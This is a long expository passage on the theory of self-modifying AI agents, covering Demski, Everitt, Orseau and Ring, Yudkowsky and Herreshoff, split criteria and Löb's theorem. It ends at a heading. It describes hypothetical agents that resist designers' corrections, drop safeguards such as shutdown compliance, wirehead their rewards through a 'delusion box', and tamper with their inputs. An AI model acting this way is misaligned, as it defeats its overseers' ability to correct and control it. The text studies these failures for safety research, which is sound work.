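Theorem 2 assumes that if another policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, the agent judges each act in that policy to be at least as good as its own act. It follows that the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues don't think this explains much. The agent trusts its later decisions only because the theorem assumes it thinks well of them.

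Theorem 3 gives a more informative account. In terms of the robot, its assumptions are as follows:

- *Limited self-modification.* Soldering changes exactly one entry in the policy, for some other observation, and the act it forces is not self-modifying.
- *Fine-grained fairness.* Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder would be if the robot were already going to write the numbers on Tuesday.
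- *Faith in joint argmax.* If Tuesday's act is whatever belongs to the best combination for the two days, the robot expects to do at least as well as that best combination.
- *Action coordination.* The robot is certain that the best act for Tuesday on its own is also Tuesday's part of the best combination.
- *Knowledge of decision procedure.* The robot is certain that it will follow its decision rule on Tuesday, though it needn't know which act the rule will select.

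Suppose that soldering and pretending each use up $1 of materials, and that writing the numbers earns $20 as before. The proof then runs like this:

1. Soldering is worth $19, the same as pretending to solder and then writing the numbers.
2. This is no more than the best combination of an unmarked act on Monday and any act on Tuesday. That combination is to rest and then write, which is worth $20.
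3. By faith in joint argmax, the robot expects at least $20 if Tuesday's act is Tuesday's part of the best combination.
4. By action coordination, this is also the act that Tuesday's own calculation would select.
5. The robot is certain to follow that calculation anyway. It can therefore expect $20 from resting, without first altering its circuits.

If the robot were less confident and saw a 20% chance that it would leave the zeros on Tuesday, resting would be worth only 0.8 × $20 = $16. Soldering would still be worth $19, so the robot would rewire itself to make sure of the result.

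This proof comes closer to satisfying the Vingean principle, because the robot doesn't have to know what it will do on Tuesday. But Demski and colleagues concede that faith in joint argmax nearly violates the principle. They compare it to a chess player knowing how good the next move will be before knowing which move it is. The robot also has to form expectations about its own expectations, which raises self-reference problems that the proof doesn't address.

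They call the limit to one changed entry severe and expect to weaken it, though not to remove every limit for agents that learn from experience. A permanent change to an agent has consequences that never end, so the agent can't observe all of them in a finite time and has no way to learn whether that sort of change was a good idea.

### What the mark is for

The decision rule itself makes no use of the mark. For an observation o, UDT 1.0 selects the act a that maximises

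E[u | π*(o) = a]

where u is utility and π* stands for the agent's own policy. The comparison includes every act available at o. On Monday, the robot compares $20 for resting, $19 for soldering and $19 for pretending, and it would do the same sum if nobody had marked anything. Unlike the Gödel machine, it doesn't have a split criterion.

The theorems compare self-modifying acts with other acts, so they can't be stated without the mark. The mark also appears in the assumption of action coordination, where the best combination includes only unmarked acts for Monday. That assumption is about what the robot is certain of, so the robot's beliefs must distinguish marked from unmarked acts, even though its decision rule doesn't.

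In an appendix, Demski and colleagues give an alternative theorem that keeps the distinction out of the robot's beliefs. Its coordination assumption applies to each unmarked act individually, but this requires the agent to be certain that learning any one of its unmarked acts elsewhere wouldn't change its best act here. The button game violates this requirement, because an agent that expects its other choice to be red should press red, but should press green if it learns that the other choice is green.

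If a designer forgot to mark soldering, the robot's expected utilities would stay the same, but the theorem would no longer guarantee that an ordinary act is at least as good as soldering. A missing mark is therefore less dangerous here than under a strict rule for construction, where an unrecognised successor could go unchecked.

The designer must decide which part of the robot is program and which is memory before the program can be treated as a known object, and that decision determines which acts should be marked as self-modification. The model counts memory as part of what the agent observes, so leaving a note for Tuesday's robot is not a self-modification. But if the policy is "do whatever the note instructs", notes can achieve everything that soldering could, and the robot may change its behaviour completely without performing a marked act.

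The model also assumes that the list of entries each marked act changes is given. Demski and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a more realistic treatment would derive this list from an understanding of what the act does. Someone can write the list by hand for soldering, but for an act such as carrying its memory chips past a strong magnet, the agent would first have to work out the physical effects. It would then know enough to evaluate the act whether or not the act was marked.

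These lists contain only entries in the agent's own policy, so they leave out agents built elsewhere. Suppose the robot can spend Monday building a second robot that will write 2 and 6 on Tuesday. This act has no mark or twin. UDT compares it with resting, as it would any other act, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the second robot has the first one's decision rule or any of its limits. Demski and colleagues define trust broadly enough to apply between separate agents, but their theorems cover only changes an agent makes to its own policy.

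### Every act chooses the next program

Marks are unnecessary if every act is also a choice of program. In Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, an act has two parts:

a = (world act, next policy)

The world act affects the environment, and the policy named in the second part determines the agent's next act. An agent that wants to stay as it is names its current policy again. Everitt and colleagues therefore don't have to separate acts that modify the agent from those that don't. They treat an act that leaves the agent unchanged as a special case, as Fallenstein and Soares did.

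In this approach, each act names a policy, but acts cannot name every possible policy. A policy specifies an act for every possible history, so there are more possible policies than acts. Everitt and colleagues let acts refer to policies by names, such as the texts of computer programs, and accept that some policies have no name. Demski and colleagues avoid a similar problem by starting from a fixed set of acts and then marking some of them.

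Learning doesn't count as a change of policy here. A learning algorithm such as Q-learning responds differently to the same position after more experience, but it follows one fixed rule that takes the whole history into account. A change of policy would replace that rule. Everitt and colleagues mention a humanoid robot that plugs itself into a computer terminal to patch its code, and a Mars rover that damages its computer by driving into a rock. A designer listing self-modifying actions would probably include plugging into the terminal but might overlook driving into a rock.

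### Three ways to value a change of goal

In a second version of the model, with each act the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy. Everitt and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and gets a reward for winning. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Whether the agent uses this command depends on how it values the future.

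- A *hedonistic* agent judges each future situation by the utility function it will have then.
- An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function and predicts the future as if its current policy will stay in place.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its current utility function, but it takes into account that the new policy will choose its later moves.

Suppose a win is worth 1, and the agent will win 60% of its later games if it keeps trying but only 10% if it stops caring about the result. The expected utility of a later game is then as follows:

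| Agent | Keep the goal | Use the command | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Uses the command |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.1 | Keeps the goal |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem for each row. For the hedonistic agent, no policy can beat one that switches to the constant utility function at every step, because that policy gets the highest possible value whatever happens on the board. Afterwards the agent may play badly or not at all. In the worst case, it cares only about surviving to keep its utility at 1, which could make it hard to stop.

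The ignorant agent doesn't want to change its goal, but it has no reason to avoid doing so. It assigns the same value to two acts that differ only in the policy they install, even if one of those policies would ruin it. Designers are likely to produce such an agent if they treat it as separate from its environment, as Alexei is from his video game. The agent might damage its own circuits without considering the effect on its later choices.

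The theorem for the realistic agent is more reassuring. If the initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent adopts will also choose optimally by the original utility function. An optimal policy won't select a replacement that would choose worse after some input, because every input has some chance of occurring, so adopting the replacement would lower the expected utility. The next policy must therefore also be optimal, and the same reasoning applies to its choice of successor.

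This holds only for situations that can arise. The agent may adopt a policy that would play terribly in positions it will never reach. It may also make useful changes, such as switching to a faster program that chooses the same moves. Everitt and colleagues point out that penalizing every self-modification in the utility function would prevent such improvements, and that it may be hard to write a utility function that permits only the good changes. Their realistic agent needs no such penalty, because it rejects harmful changes for the same reason it rejects bad chess moves.

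Hibbard had proved a similar result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that changes itself only if this strictly increases the value it expects. Hibbard considers that requirement reasonable because a change that brings no improvement isn't worth the effort. Everitt and colleagues drop the requirement, so their agent stays safe even if it breaks ties at random. An ignorant agent is safe only if it breaks ties in favour of staying the same.

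### What the realistic agent throws away

The realistic agent preserves its original utility function even if that function is wrong, so it will resist designers who want to correct their mistake. An agent that is supposed to learn people's values may have a similar problem. If learning changes its utility function over time, the agent has a reason to rewrite itself to stop learning, because it judges the later values to be worse by its current ones.

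A realistic agent may also delete the part of its program that makes it explore. Designers often make a learning agent act at random on, say, 5% of occasions so that it doesn't settle too early on a false picture of the world, but random acts usually lower expected utility. The satisficer that becomes a maximiser loses its limit in much the same way. Using a single criterion for all acts protects only what the utility function rewards, so a designer who wants to keep anything else in the program has to protect it another way.

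The theorem also assumes that the environment responds only to world acts, not to changes in the agent's policy. Like policy fairness, this excludes the trader who inspects circuits before making a deal. Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent knows what each act will change in itself. Everitt and colleagues call relaxing this last assumption an important next step. A rover that doesn't know the rock will damage its computer evaluates the drive just as an ignorant agent would, even if it is realistic about the changes it understands.

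The agent therefore still has to recognise self-modification, but it does so by predicting which program will run after an act rather than by deciding whether the act belongs to a special class. This seems more manageable, because the agent already predicts the effects of its acts and can be uncertain about this effect too. If the rover estimates a 10% chance that a route will damage its computer, it can include that chance in the route's expected value without deciding whether driving there counts as self-modification.

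### When the environment can edit the program

An earlier model leaves room for this kind of uncertainty. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents* (2011), Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring introduced agents that choose their own next program, in an environment that can read their code but not change it. They found that these agents were mortal in a sense, because an agent could rewrite itself into something that no longer pursued its utility function, and the original agent would then no longer exist.

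In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau went further and let the environment write to the agent's code as well. At each step, the agent proposes its next program, and the environment returns the program that will run, which may be different. The agent treats the returned program as part of its observation. To value an act, it considers each program the environment might return, weights it by its probability, and works out what that program would do next. The calculation can therefore include accidents and interference by other people in the same way as deliberate rewrites.

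Agents in this model can also use a *delusion box*, a device that alters their inputs before they reach the sensors. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent seeking rewards will program the box to report the maximum reward, 1, at every step. It will do so once it assigns the box's existence a probability above 1/(2 − r), if not sooner, where r is its average reward without the box. With an average reward of 0.5, the threshold is two thirds. Agents that seek a goal or try to predict their inputs also use the box. Only an agent that seeks knowledge does not use it constantly, because it learns little about the world from inputs it makes up itself.

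None of this requires a change to the agent's program. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine's proof requirement wouldn't prevent any of it. Everitt and colleagues similarly admit that their chess player, which keeps its utility function, might still tamper with the chess program so that it reports wins. A rule that protects cells 1 to 4,000 doesn't protect the wires that feed them.

Putting a higher value on the program itself isn't a good remedy. Ring and Orseau describe a *survival agent*, whose utility at each step is 1 if its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. Suppose its environment deletes the code for one step whenever the agent performs a certain act, and then restores it. Once the agent considers this likely enough, it never performs that act again, so it won't find out if the environment later stops deleting the code. Under some conditions, a reward-seeking agent with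 a delusion box behaves the same way as a survival agent, because the box already gives it the highest reward and it only has to avoid losing the program that operates the box.

In *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, Orseau and Ring (2012) put the agent entirely inside its environment. The environment can still modify the agent's program, but now it also runs the program and limits the program's time and space. In the earlier paper, an infinitely fast device outside the environment ran the program, so the agent could always be found in one place.

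If there is only one such place, an agent built elsewhere is part of the environment. Everitt and colleagues' theorem applies to each policy that the agent installs in itself, but assembling a second machine is a world act, like moving a pawn. A realistic agent will still judge this act by its consequences, so it won't knowingly build a machine that makes things worse by its own utility function. However, the theorem's guarantee that every later policy is optimal doesn't extend to the machine, which may have a different goal from the start.

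The survival agent shows that the two questions can have very different answers. Suppose it could start an exact copy of itself on another computer, but only by erasing its own code. If it did, its utility would fall to 0, even though the same program was still running on the other computer. It could also fill a room with machines unlike itself without lowering its utility, as long as none of them changed its code.

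## Where the inside of an agent ends

A program that occupies cells 1 to 4,000 has a clear inside, so a designer could protect it with a stricter rule than the one for the rest of the world. There is a good reason to want this. A wrong number in the registers costs $1000 once, but a wrong line in the program may cost $1000 on every later puzzle. Let R be an extra requirement on A1's program, for instance that it still obeys the shutdown button. The split criterion is then:

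- A1 performs an outward act b only with a proof of @b → (∅ ∨ G).
- A1 makes an internal change c only with a proof of @c → ((∅ ∨ G) ∧ R).

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff raise several objections to criteria of this kind, and the plainest concerns hardware.

### A new processor

Suppose A1 buys a faster processor and ends up running on it:

1. A1 orders the processor, which arrives in a box.
2. A1 loads a program for checking proofs onto it.
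3. A1 plugs it into its own circuit board.
4. A1 sends it some proofs and compares the answers with its own.
5. A1 stops checking proofs itself and relies on the new processor.
6. A1 moves everything else across and switches off the old processor.

The objection requires only that objects can become parts of an agent and that they can do so gradually. A split criterion needs a step at which the stricter rule starts to apply, and every candidate for that step has a drawback.

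If the stricter rule applies from the moment A1 buys a processor, it also covers a processor that A1 buys for a customer. If it applies only once A1 plugs the processor in, it also covers a desk lamp with the same sort of plug, and it comes too late for the program that A1 loaded at step 2 under the looser rule. A rule based on addresses does worst, because at step 5 A1 may have to change only one cell, the one that determines where it sends its proofs. After step 6, the stricter rule still protects cells 1 to 4,000, even though the program in them no longer runs.

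The designer could fix this case by requiring, at step 5, a proof of R that covers everything on the new processor. But A1 would then have to work out which program will control the registers after the act, and could no longer rely on the address of the write.

A single criterion doesn't make the hardware any easier to understand. A1 still has to know whether the processor is faulty, what plugging it in will do and how the new program behaves. These are all questions about consequences, though, and A1 can answer them without deciding when the processor became part of it. In his report on causal graphs, Soares gives a condition for an agent that isn't sure its attempt to install a program will succeed:

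P(failure) × EU(failure) + P(success) × EU(new fallback) ≥ EU(old fallback)

Suppose A1's default routine would earn $6 on the old processor and $20 on the new one, and a failed installation costs $1000. With a 1% chance of failure, the left side is 0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $1000 = $9.80. This is more than $6, so A1 may go ahead, provided it can also show that the new program will depart from its default only for something at least as good. With a 2% chance of failure, the left side is −$0.40, so A1 has to keep the old processor.

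The processor could also be one of many. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving system may eventually spread over a large number of computers, none of which is "the agent" by itself. If A1 rents processors by the hour, the list of protected cells has to change every hour. Someone then has to decide whether updating that list is an internal change or an outward act.

### The parts that read a goal

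R could instead require that the text of the goal never change, which is the literal-copy proposal applied to A1's own program. For example, cells 1 to 40 might contain the text "the sum is 8 and the product is 12". Yudkowsky and Herreshoff object that such a text keeps its meaning only if the parts that read it also stay fixed.

For example, A1 might, without changing any symbol of its goal, replace the routine that reads numerals with one that reads them in base thirteen. The numeral 8 still means eight, but 12 now means fifteen (one thirteen and two ones). The new version finds two numbers with the sum 8 and the product 15, writes 3 and 5, and loses $1000.

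Under the split criterion, A1 would reject this routine because it couldn't prove that the new version will bring about ∅ or G. The rejection comes entirely from the requirement to prove consequences, and the frozen text contributes nothing. A designer who wants the text itself to protect the goal has to freeze the routine that reads numerals, then the routine that multiplies, then the sensors that report what the registers contain, and A1 can no longer improve any of them.

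Goals about the physical world are harder to freeze. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) considers agents judged by how much diamond they make, where diamond means carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms. An agent can easily identify what to count if it models the world as made of atoms. If it then discovers quantum mechanics, something in its new model will still correspond to atoms, but the correspondence may be convoluted and full of edge cases. An agent with a frozen method of finding atoms would therefore have to keep its old physics or risk losing track of its goal. *Embedded Agency* calls this sort of discovery an *ontological crisis* and lists it as an open problem.

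Demski and colleagues argue more generally that a desirable property is unlikely to persist in isolation, because the argument that it will persist relies on other properties of the agent, which must also persist. They don't count the details of the hardware among these properties, as long as the hardware runs the software faithfully.

That exception suggests how far the freezing has to spread. A1 can replace its multiplication routine with a faster one that always gives the same products, because the goal depends on what the routine does, not how. To do this safely, A1 needs a proof that the products will be the same, since comparing the two texts would only show that they differ. So the objection is strong against freezing a program's text and considerably weaker against fixing what its parts do.

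### Two routes to one program

Another objection is that the stricter rule for internal changes is futile while the rule for outward acts remains loose. Let Q be a program that lacks R, and suppose A1 could end up running Q in two ways. An internal change, c, writes Q into cells 1 to 4,000. An outward act, b, starts events in the outside world that end with Q in the same cells. A1 can prove that each action leads to ∅ or G. The split criterion rejects c and permits b, although both end with A1 running Q.

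The argument relies on two premises:

- Reaching ∅ or G doesn't guarantee R. (If it did, R would be redundant.)
- At least one outward act that provably leads to ∅ or G also leaves A1 without R.

If both premises hold, the criterion only prevents A1 from removing R by one route, so A1's later versions may still lack R. But Demski and colleagues say that a safe design must not be motivated to remove its safeguards, whether by modifying itself directly or by manipulating people.

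A1 can also use an outward act to start Q on another machine without changing its own program. A1 then satisfies R for as long as it runs, but its successor, which runs Q, never satisfies it.

This claim concerns what the criterion permits, not what A1 will do. An agent that gains nothing by losing R may never look for an act like b, but a designer who could count on that would have little need for the stricter rule.

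### Sealed machines and wider rules

These objections are much weaker if the program never alters its hardware. A chess program on a sealed computer whose only outputs are moves, for example, will never buy a processor, and if no move can change its memory, no outward act can remove R. A split criterion would then work as its designer intends and be easy to enforce.

The designer still has to establish that the computer is sealed. The chess player that Everitt and colleagues describe also only typed moves, until a bug in the text interface let it replace its utility function. Soares mentions a real case from 2002, in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an automated search to design an oscillating circuit. The search produced a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The designers probably would not have listed those tracks among the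 inputs.

Even a program that only computes affects its surroundings. In a game that Soares calls *Heating Up*, an agent faces a box of ten prizes. It can take one prize, or crack the box open with a very long calculation and take all ten. The box contains a thermometer and destroys everything inside if the agent gets too hot.

| | Agent stays cool | Agent overheats |
|---|---|---|
| Take one prize | 1 | 0 |
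| Crack the box | 10 | 0 |

If taking one prize is safe and the long calculation overheats the agent with probability q, cracking the box is worth 10 × (1 − q), which is better than 1 whenever q is below 0.9. But the agent can estimate q only if it treats its own thinking as a physical process that gives off heat. An internal change that makes the agent search for longer is also an act on the box. On fixed hardware, the address of a change therefore identifies where it starts, but its effects can spread beyond that address.

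Another reply is to keep the split but extend the strict rule, so that R must hold for every agent that A1 creates or alters. This closes the gap, because it forbids starting Q on another machine and also forbids the detour through the outside world, which alters A1. But A1 must again decide which of its acts create or alter an agent. This brings back the cases of thermostats, hired mathematicians and searches that happen to find an optimizer, which the move to self-modification was meant to avoid.

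A less ambitious extension would have A1 require a proof of (∅ ∨ G) ∧ R for every act, where R still refers only to A1's own program. Writing 2 and 6 passes, because it leaves the program unchanged. Both c and b fail, because both end with A1 running Q. A1 needs no test for agency, and this seems the better repair if the aim is to protect A1 itself. But it is no longer a split criterion, and it doesn't cover a copy of Q on another machine. It also needs a definition of "A1's own program" that still works after A1 has moved to a new processor.

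### A mind outside the world

These objections stem from a more general charge, that a split criterion is a kind of *Cartesian dualism*. The philosopher René Descartes held that the mind is a non-physical substance, separate from the body. Orseau and Ring see a similar separation in the usual framework for artificial agents. The agent sends actions to an environment and receives observations from it, but its computation takes place outside that environment.

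The standard example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learning agent. It considers every computable environment but is itself uncomputable, so none of those environments could contain it. *Embedded Agency* describes AIXI as made of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than its surroundings.

Scaling the agent down doesn't solve the problem. Soares imagines a predictor that considers only environments whose programs are reasonably short and run for at most t steps per turn. The predictor itself needs more than t steps per turn to work through all of these, so any environment that contains it must also run for more than t steps per turn. Because the predictor has ruled out all such environments, it assigns zero probability to its own existence.

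Orseau and Ring warn that, in practice, an agent may take large risks if it doesn't recognise that something could alter its memory or its computer. It would also fail to foresee harmless changes. They note that neither AIXI nor the Gödel machine can predict, even in principle, that people will give them new sensors or more efficient code. An outsider could offer the Gödel machine a new program together with a proof that it is better, but this would need a special protocol.

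The charge fits A1 less well. A1 knows that its program is in memory cells, and it can predict what a strong magnet would do to them. Its model of the world needn't contain a dualist boundary, even if its rule for acting does. An operating system also treats certain memory as special without making a metaphysical mistake. But nothing in physics makes cell 4,000 more important than cell 4,001, so a rule that depends on the difference is only as reliable as whatever maintains the boundary between them.

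Models with a single criterion may also keep a boundary for ordinary use. Fallenstein and Soares include a probability, P′(∗), that the "Cartesian boundary" between agent and environment is about to break down, so that the agent's next step is no longer to receive an observation and choose an act. In the causal graphs that Soares later used, P′(∗) is the probability that the agent fails to install the intended program, like the 1% chance in the processor example. The agent therefore counts the failure of its own boundary as a possible result of an act.

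### An agent that its environment computes

Orseau and Ring can do without the boundary between agent and environment in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, where the environment both modifies and runs the agent's program. The environment can read and write the agent's memory directly, so the two need no separate channel for actions and observations, and their steps merge into one.

What remains is a series of states, π1, π2, π3 and so on. The first is the program that the programmers write. The environment, ρ, gives the probability of each possible next state after a given history. The value of a history is

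V(π<t) = Σ ρ(πt | π<t) × [γt × u(π1:t) + V(π1:t)]

The sum covers every possible next state πt. Here π<t is the history before step t, and π1:t is the history up to and including it. The utility function u gives each history a number between 0 and 1, and γt is the weight of step t. The best agent, π*, is the highest-value initial program of at most l bits, where l is the length the programmers are prepared to write. The limit applies only to the first state, and the program may grow or shrink afterwards.

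Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours, according to fixed rules. The agent is a block of cells containing a small pattern called its "heart", and u is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. *Gliders*, patterns that travel across the grid, can destroy the heart.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the steps after the first have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that a destroyed heart never recovers. A block that sits still has a 50% chance of keeping its heart through each step, so its value is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, or about 0.33. A block that detects gliders and moves out of the way has a 90% chance at each step, so its value is about 0.82, and the programmers should choose it.

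When this block dodges a glider, cells on one side of it switch off and cells on the other side switch on. The agent moves through the world, and the cells that make it up also change. The formula has no separate symbols for the movement and the change, and no symbol for an act. The split criterion can't be written in these terms unless someone adds a boundary.

Orseau and Ring say that the boundary between agent and environment may quickly blur or disappear once the two interact. After the first step, πt is better understood as a window onto the part of the environment that u depends on. The window could follow the block as it drifts across the grid, or it could cover the whole grid if u counts live cells anywhere. In A1's case, the new processor would never have to cross a boundary into the agent. A machine that A1 builds across the room would have whatever value u assigns it, whether or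 not it is an agent.

A designer could also write R into u, as Orseau and Ring do with the heart. Losing R would then lower the value whether the agent, a glider or another machine caused the loss. But if R is only a pattern of cells, the freezing objection applies again, because the heart may be intact long after every cell that once responded to it has changed.

Orseau and Ring admit that removing the line this way makes an agent's actions less explicit, which they consider a step backward for narrow AI, meaning systems built for limited tasks. The formula also doesn't identify agents, and "What is an agent?" is among the questions they hope the framework will help people discuss. Soares objects that someone has to supply ρ, which already contains all the relevant beliefs about the environment, so the formula does little to explain how an agent inside the world could learn about it. Orseau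 and Ring also say that people greatly lack insight into ρ. These gaps are serious for anyone trying to build an agent, but they matter less to the question of whether a theory of agents needs the line at all.

The formula also ranks programs before they start, whereas A1 needs a criterion for acts while it is running. Fallenstein and Soares connect the two by arguing that an agent choosing its next version is in much the same position as the programmers who chose its first. Like the programmers, it has to convince itself that later versions will behave well, even if they are copies of itself.

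## A looser rule for internal changes and Löb's theorem

The split criteria in the last section made internal changes harder to approve than outward acts. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also consider a criterion that makes internal changes easier to approve, and the technical case for this one is stronger. A1's argument needs to infer that a statement is true because A0 has proved it, and Löb's theorem blocks that inference. A looser rule for internal changes lets an agent approve its next version without it.

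### Löb's theorem

Let T be a proof system that can handle ordinary arithmetic, such as ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Let □φ stand for "T contains a proof of φ". T can express this because a proof is a finite string of symbols, and numbers can encode strings. Anyone who relies on T presumably believes □φ → φ for every statement φ. But Martin Löb proved in 1955 that

if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

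T can therefore prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only for statements that it proves anyway.

The proof needs three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- *Necessitation*: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- *Axiom K*: if an implication and its first half both have proofs, so does its second half.
- *Axiom 4*: □φ → □□φ.

It also needs a sentence L that is equivalent to □L → φ, or in words, "if this sentence has a proof, then φ". Kurt Gödel's technique for constructing self-referring sentences guarantees that L exists. Now suppose that T proves □φ → φ.

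1. If L has a proof, then so does □L → φ, because the two are equivalent.
2. If L has a proof, then so does □L, by Axiom 4.
3. If L has a proof, then so does φ, by Axiom K. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □L → □φ.
4. T also proves □φ → φ, by assumption. Together with step 3, this gives □L → φ.
5. But □L → φ is equivalent to L, so T has now proved L.
6. By necessitation, T proves □L.
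7. Steps 4 and 6 give φ.

If φ is the statement 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that T is consistent. If T proved this, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1, so no consistent T can prove its own consistency. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Limiting the length of proofs doesn't avoid the problem. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) states a version of the theorem for searches with a bound k. Suppose the system can show, for all large k, that φ[k] is true if a search with bound k would find a proof of it. Then there is such a proof for every k above some threshold. Much the same theorem therefore applies to a real machine that stops searching after a while.

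### Where A1's argument stops

Suppose A1 and A0 both use T. From A0's design, A1 knows that for every act b open to A0,

@b → □[@b → (∅ ∨ G)]

To approve A0, A1 needs the same statement without the box, @b → (∅ ∨ G). It could remove the box if it could prove

□[@b → (∅ ∨ G)] → (@b → (∅ ∨ G))

This has the form □φ → φ. For writing 2 and 6, A1 can prove it by checking the sum and the product and proving the right-hand side directly. But to approve A0 without working out which act A0 will choose, A1 needs the statement for 3 and 5 as well. If T proved that, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that writing 3 and 5 leads to ∅ or G. A0 searches T for such proofs, so its criterion would allow it to lose $1000.

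Fallenstein and Soares reach the same conclusion. In their model, a builder would have to prove that every possible act is at least as good as the successor's fallback, which would make the fallback the worst policy.

So A1 can't approve A0 by this argument, even though A0 is flawless and A1 knows everything about its surroundings. This is the *Löbian obstacle*, and it also arises when an agent only wants to use another agent's result. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine M that may act only once it has proved a certain statement. Another machine, M′, has already found a proof in the same system. M can't infer from this that the statement is true, so apparently the best it can do is retrieve the proof and check it line by line. That proof might be astronomically long, even if there is a short proof that it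 could be constructed.

The difficulty also arises outside proof-searching machines. Many models in game theory, computer science and philosophy use a logic in which whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent can also form sentences like L, Löb's theorem makes every statement provable, including contradictions. In standard logics of belief, assuming that an agent never believes a contradiction has the same result. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* concludes that these logics are unsuitable for agents that reason about themselves, and offers two replacements that avoid the problem.

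### A countdown of theories

A1 can remove the box if A0 uses a weaker system. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom "if Tₙ proves φ, then φ" for every statement φ. An A1 that uses T₁ can trust an A0 that uses T₀. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this because T₁'s added axioms are about proofs in T₀, not in T₁. Every system in the series is consistent if ZFC with a *strongly inaccessible cardinal* is consistent. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that ZFC can't prove it exists.

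All agents in the chain can share one criterion of action, and none of them has to separate internal changes from outward acts. But the chain ends at A₀, which can't trust a successor that also uses T₀. Starting with T₇ allows seven rewrites, and starting with a higher number only delays the end. A designer could combine all the numbered systems into one and let the first agent choose any number for its successor, but that number, even if it is a million, still limits how many rewrites can follow.

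An agent limited to seven rewrites may soon run out. If leaving the program unchanged also counts as a rewrite, as it does for Fallenstein and Soares, the agent uses up a system at every step. Each new version can also prove less than the one before, which is a problem for an agent meant to improve itself.

### The rule ψ

The alternative in the 2013 paper keeps one proof system and splits the criterion. An external act needs a proof that it leads to G. An internal act needs only a proof that the acts after it will be ones for which ψ is provable. One way to write this down looks ahead a single act at a time:

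- If b is external, ψ(b) is the statement @b → G.
- If b is internal, ψ(b) is the statement @b → for every act c that might come next: @c → □ψ(c).

The agent performs b only if it has a proof of ψ(b). The definition of ψ refers to ψ itself, but the technique used to construct the sentence L makes this legitimate.

Suppose A1 wants to replace its search routine with a faster one and keep the rule ψ. It reads the new program and finds that the program performs an act c only after checking a proof of ψ(c). Therefore @c → □ψ(c) for every act c that might come next, which is what ψ requires of the replacement. A1 needs to know only that a proof of ψ(c) will exist, which it can learn from the design, so it never has to infer ψ(c) from □ψ(c).

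ψ still rejects bad replacements. If the new program might write 3 and 5 without checking anything, A1 can't prove that ψ will be provable for its next act, so it keeps the old program.

People who believe that T proves only truths can draw a stronger conclusion than A1 can. Suppose A1 has made an internal change:

1. A1 had a proof of ψ for the change. Since T proves only truths, ψ is provable for whatever act comes next.
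2. If the next act is external, T proves that it leads to G, so it does lead to G.
3. If the next act is internal, step 1 applies to it in turn.

Every external act therefore leads to G, no matter how often the agent has rewritten itself. A1 can't make this argument itself because steps 1 and 2 both rely on T proving only truths. A1 can show that its later versions will write numbers only when they have a proof of success, but it can't conclude that they will succeed.

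This position seems strange for an agent, but perhaps not harmful, since the designers chose T because they trust it. Weaver similarly thinks that changing the criteria for acting would easily handle paradoxes like M's. For example, M could act as soon as it had proved that a proof exists.

### What counts as internal

The rule is much less helpful when A1 builds A0 across the room. That is an external act, so A1 needs a proof that building A0 leads to G. To get one, A1 would have to show that what A0 proves is true, which is the same obstacle as before. A1 could therefore turn itself into A0 but couldn't build an identical A0 beside itself. A designer could extend the looser clause to all agent construction, but A1 would then need to recognise construction, which is difficult in cases like thermostats and searches.

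Misclassifying an action is also more dangerous under this looser rule than under a stricter one. Suppose A1 mistakes writing 3 and 5 for an internal change, perhaps because the registers share a memory chip with its program. The looser rule requires only that a proof will support A1's next act. A1's design guarantees this, so A1 may write the numbers and lose $1000. Similarly, A1 could approve a long calculation as an internal change even if heat from the calculation would destroy the prizes in a nearby box.

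### One clause for every act

It might seem simpler to use the looser clause for every act, which would remove the need to classify anything. Let χ be this single condition:

χ(b) is the statement @b → for every act c that might come next: @c → □χ(c).

Unfortunately, χ is provable of every act. Let X be the statement that χ holds of all acts. If T proves X, then T proves χ(c) for each act c. So for any act b, χ is provable of whatever act follows b, which is all that χ(b) requires. This argument can be carried out in T, so T proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, T proves X. Every act therefore passes the test, including writing 3 and 5.

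Adding an alternative to the condition on b doesn't help. If the condition is that b leads to G *or* that χ will be provable for the next act, the second half is always provable, so the first never matters. If the designer required both instead, writing 3 and 5 would fail, but A1 would also have to prove that each rewrite leads to G, and would face the obstacle again. The external clause in ψ avoids both problems because its claim is about the registers and applies only to acts on them.

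The same sort of circle can help two agents cooperate. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* discusses DupocBot(k), a program that can read its opponent's code. It cooperates if a search with bound k finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. When it plays a copy of itself, the statement it tries to prove is true exactly when its own search succeeds, whereas the product of 3 and 5 is the same whatever a search finds. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the search succeeds for all sufficiently large k, so both copies cooperate.

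### Putting a task off forever

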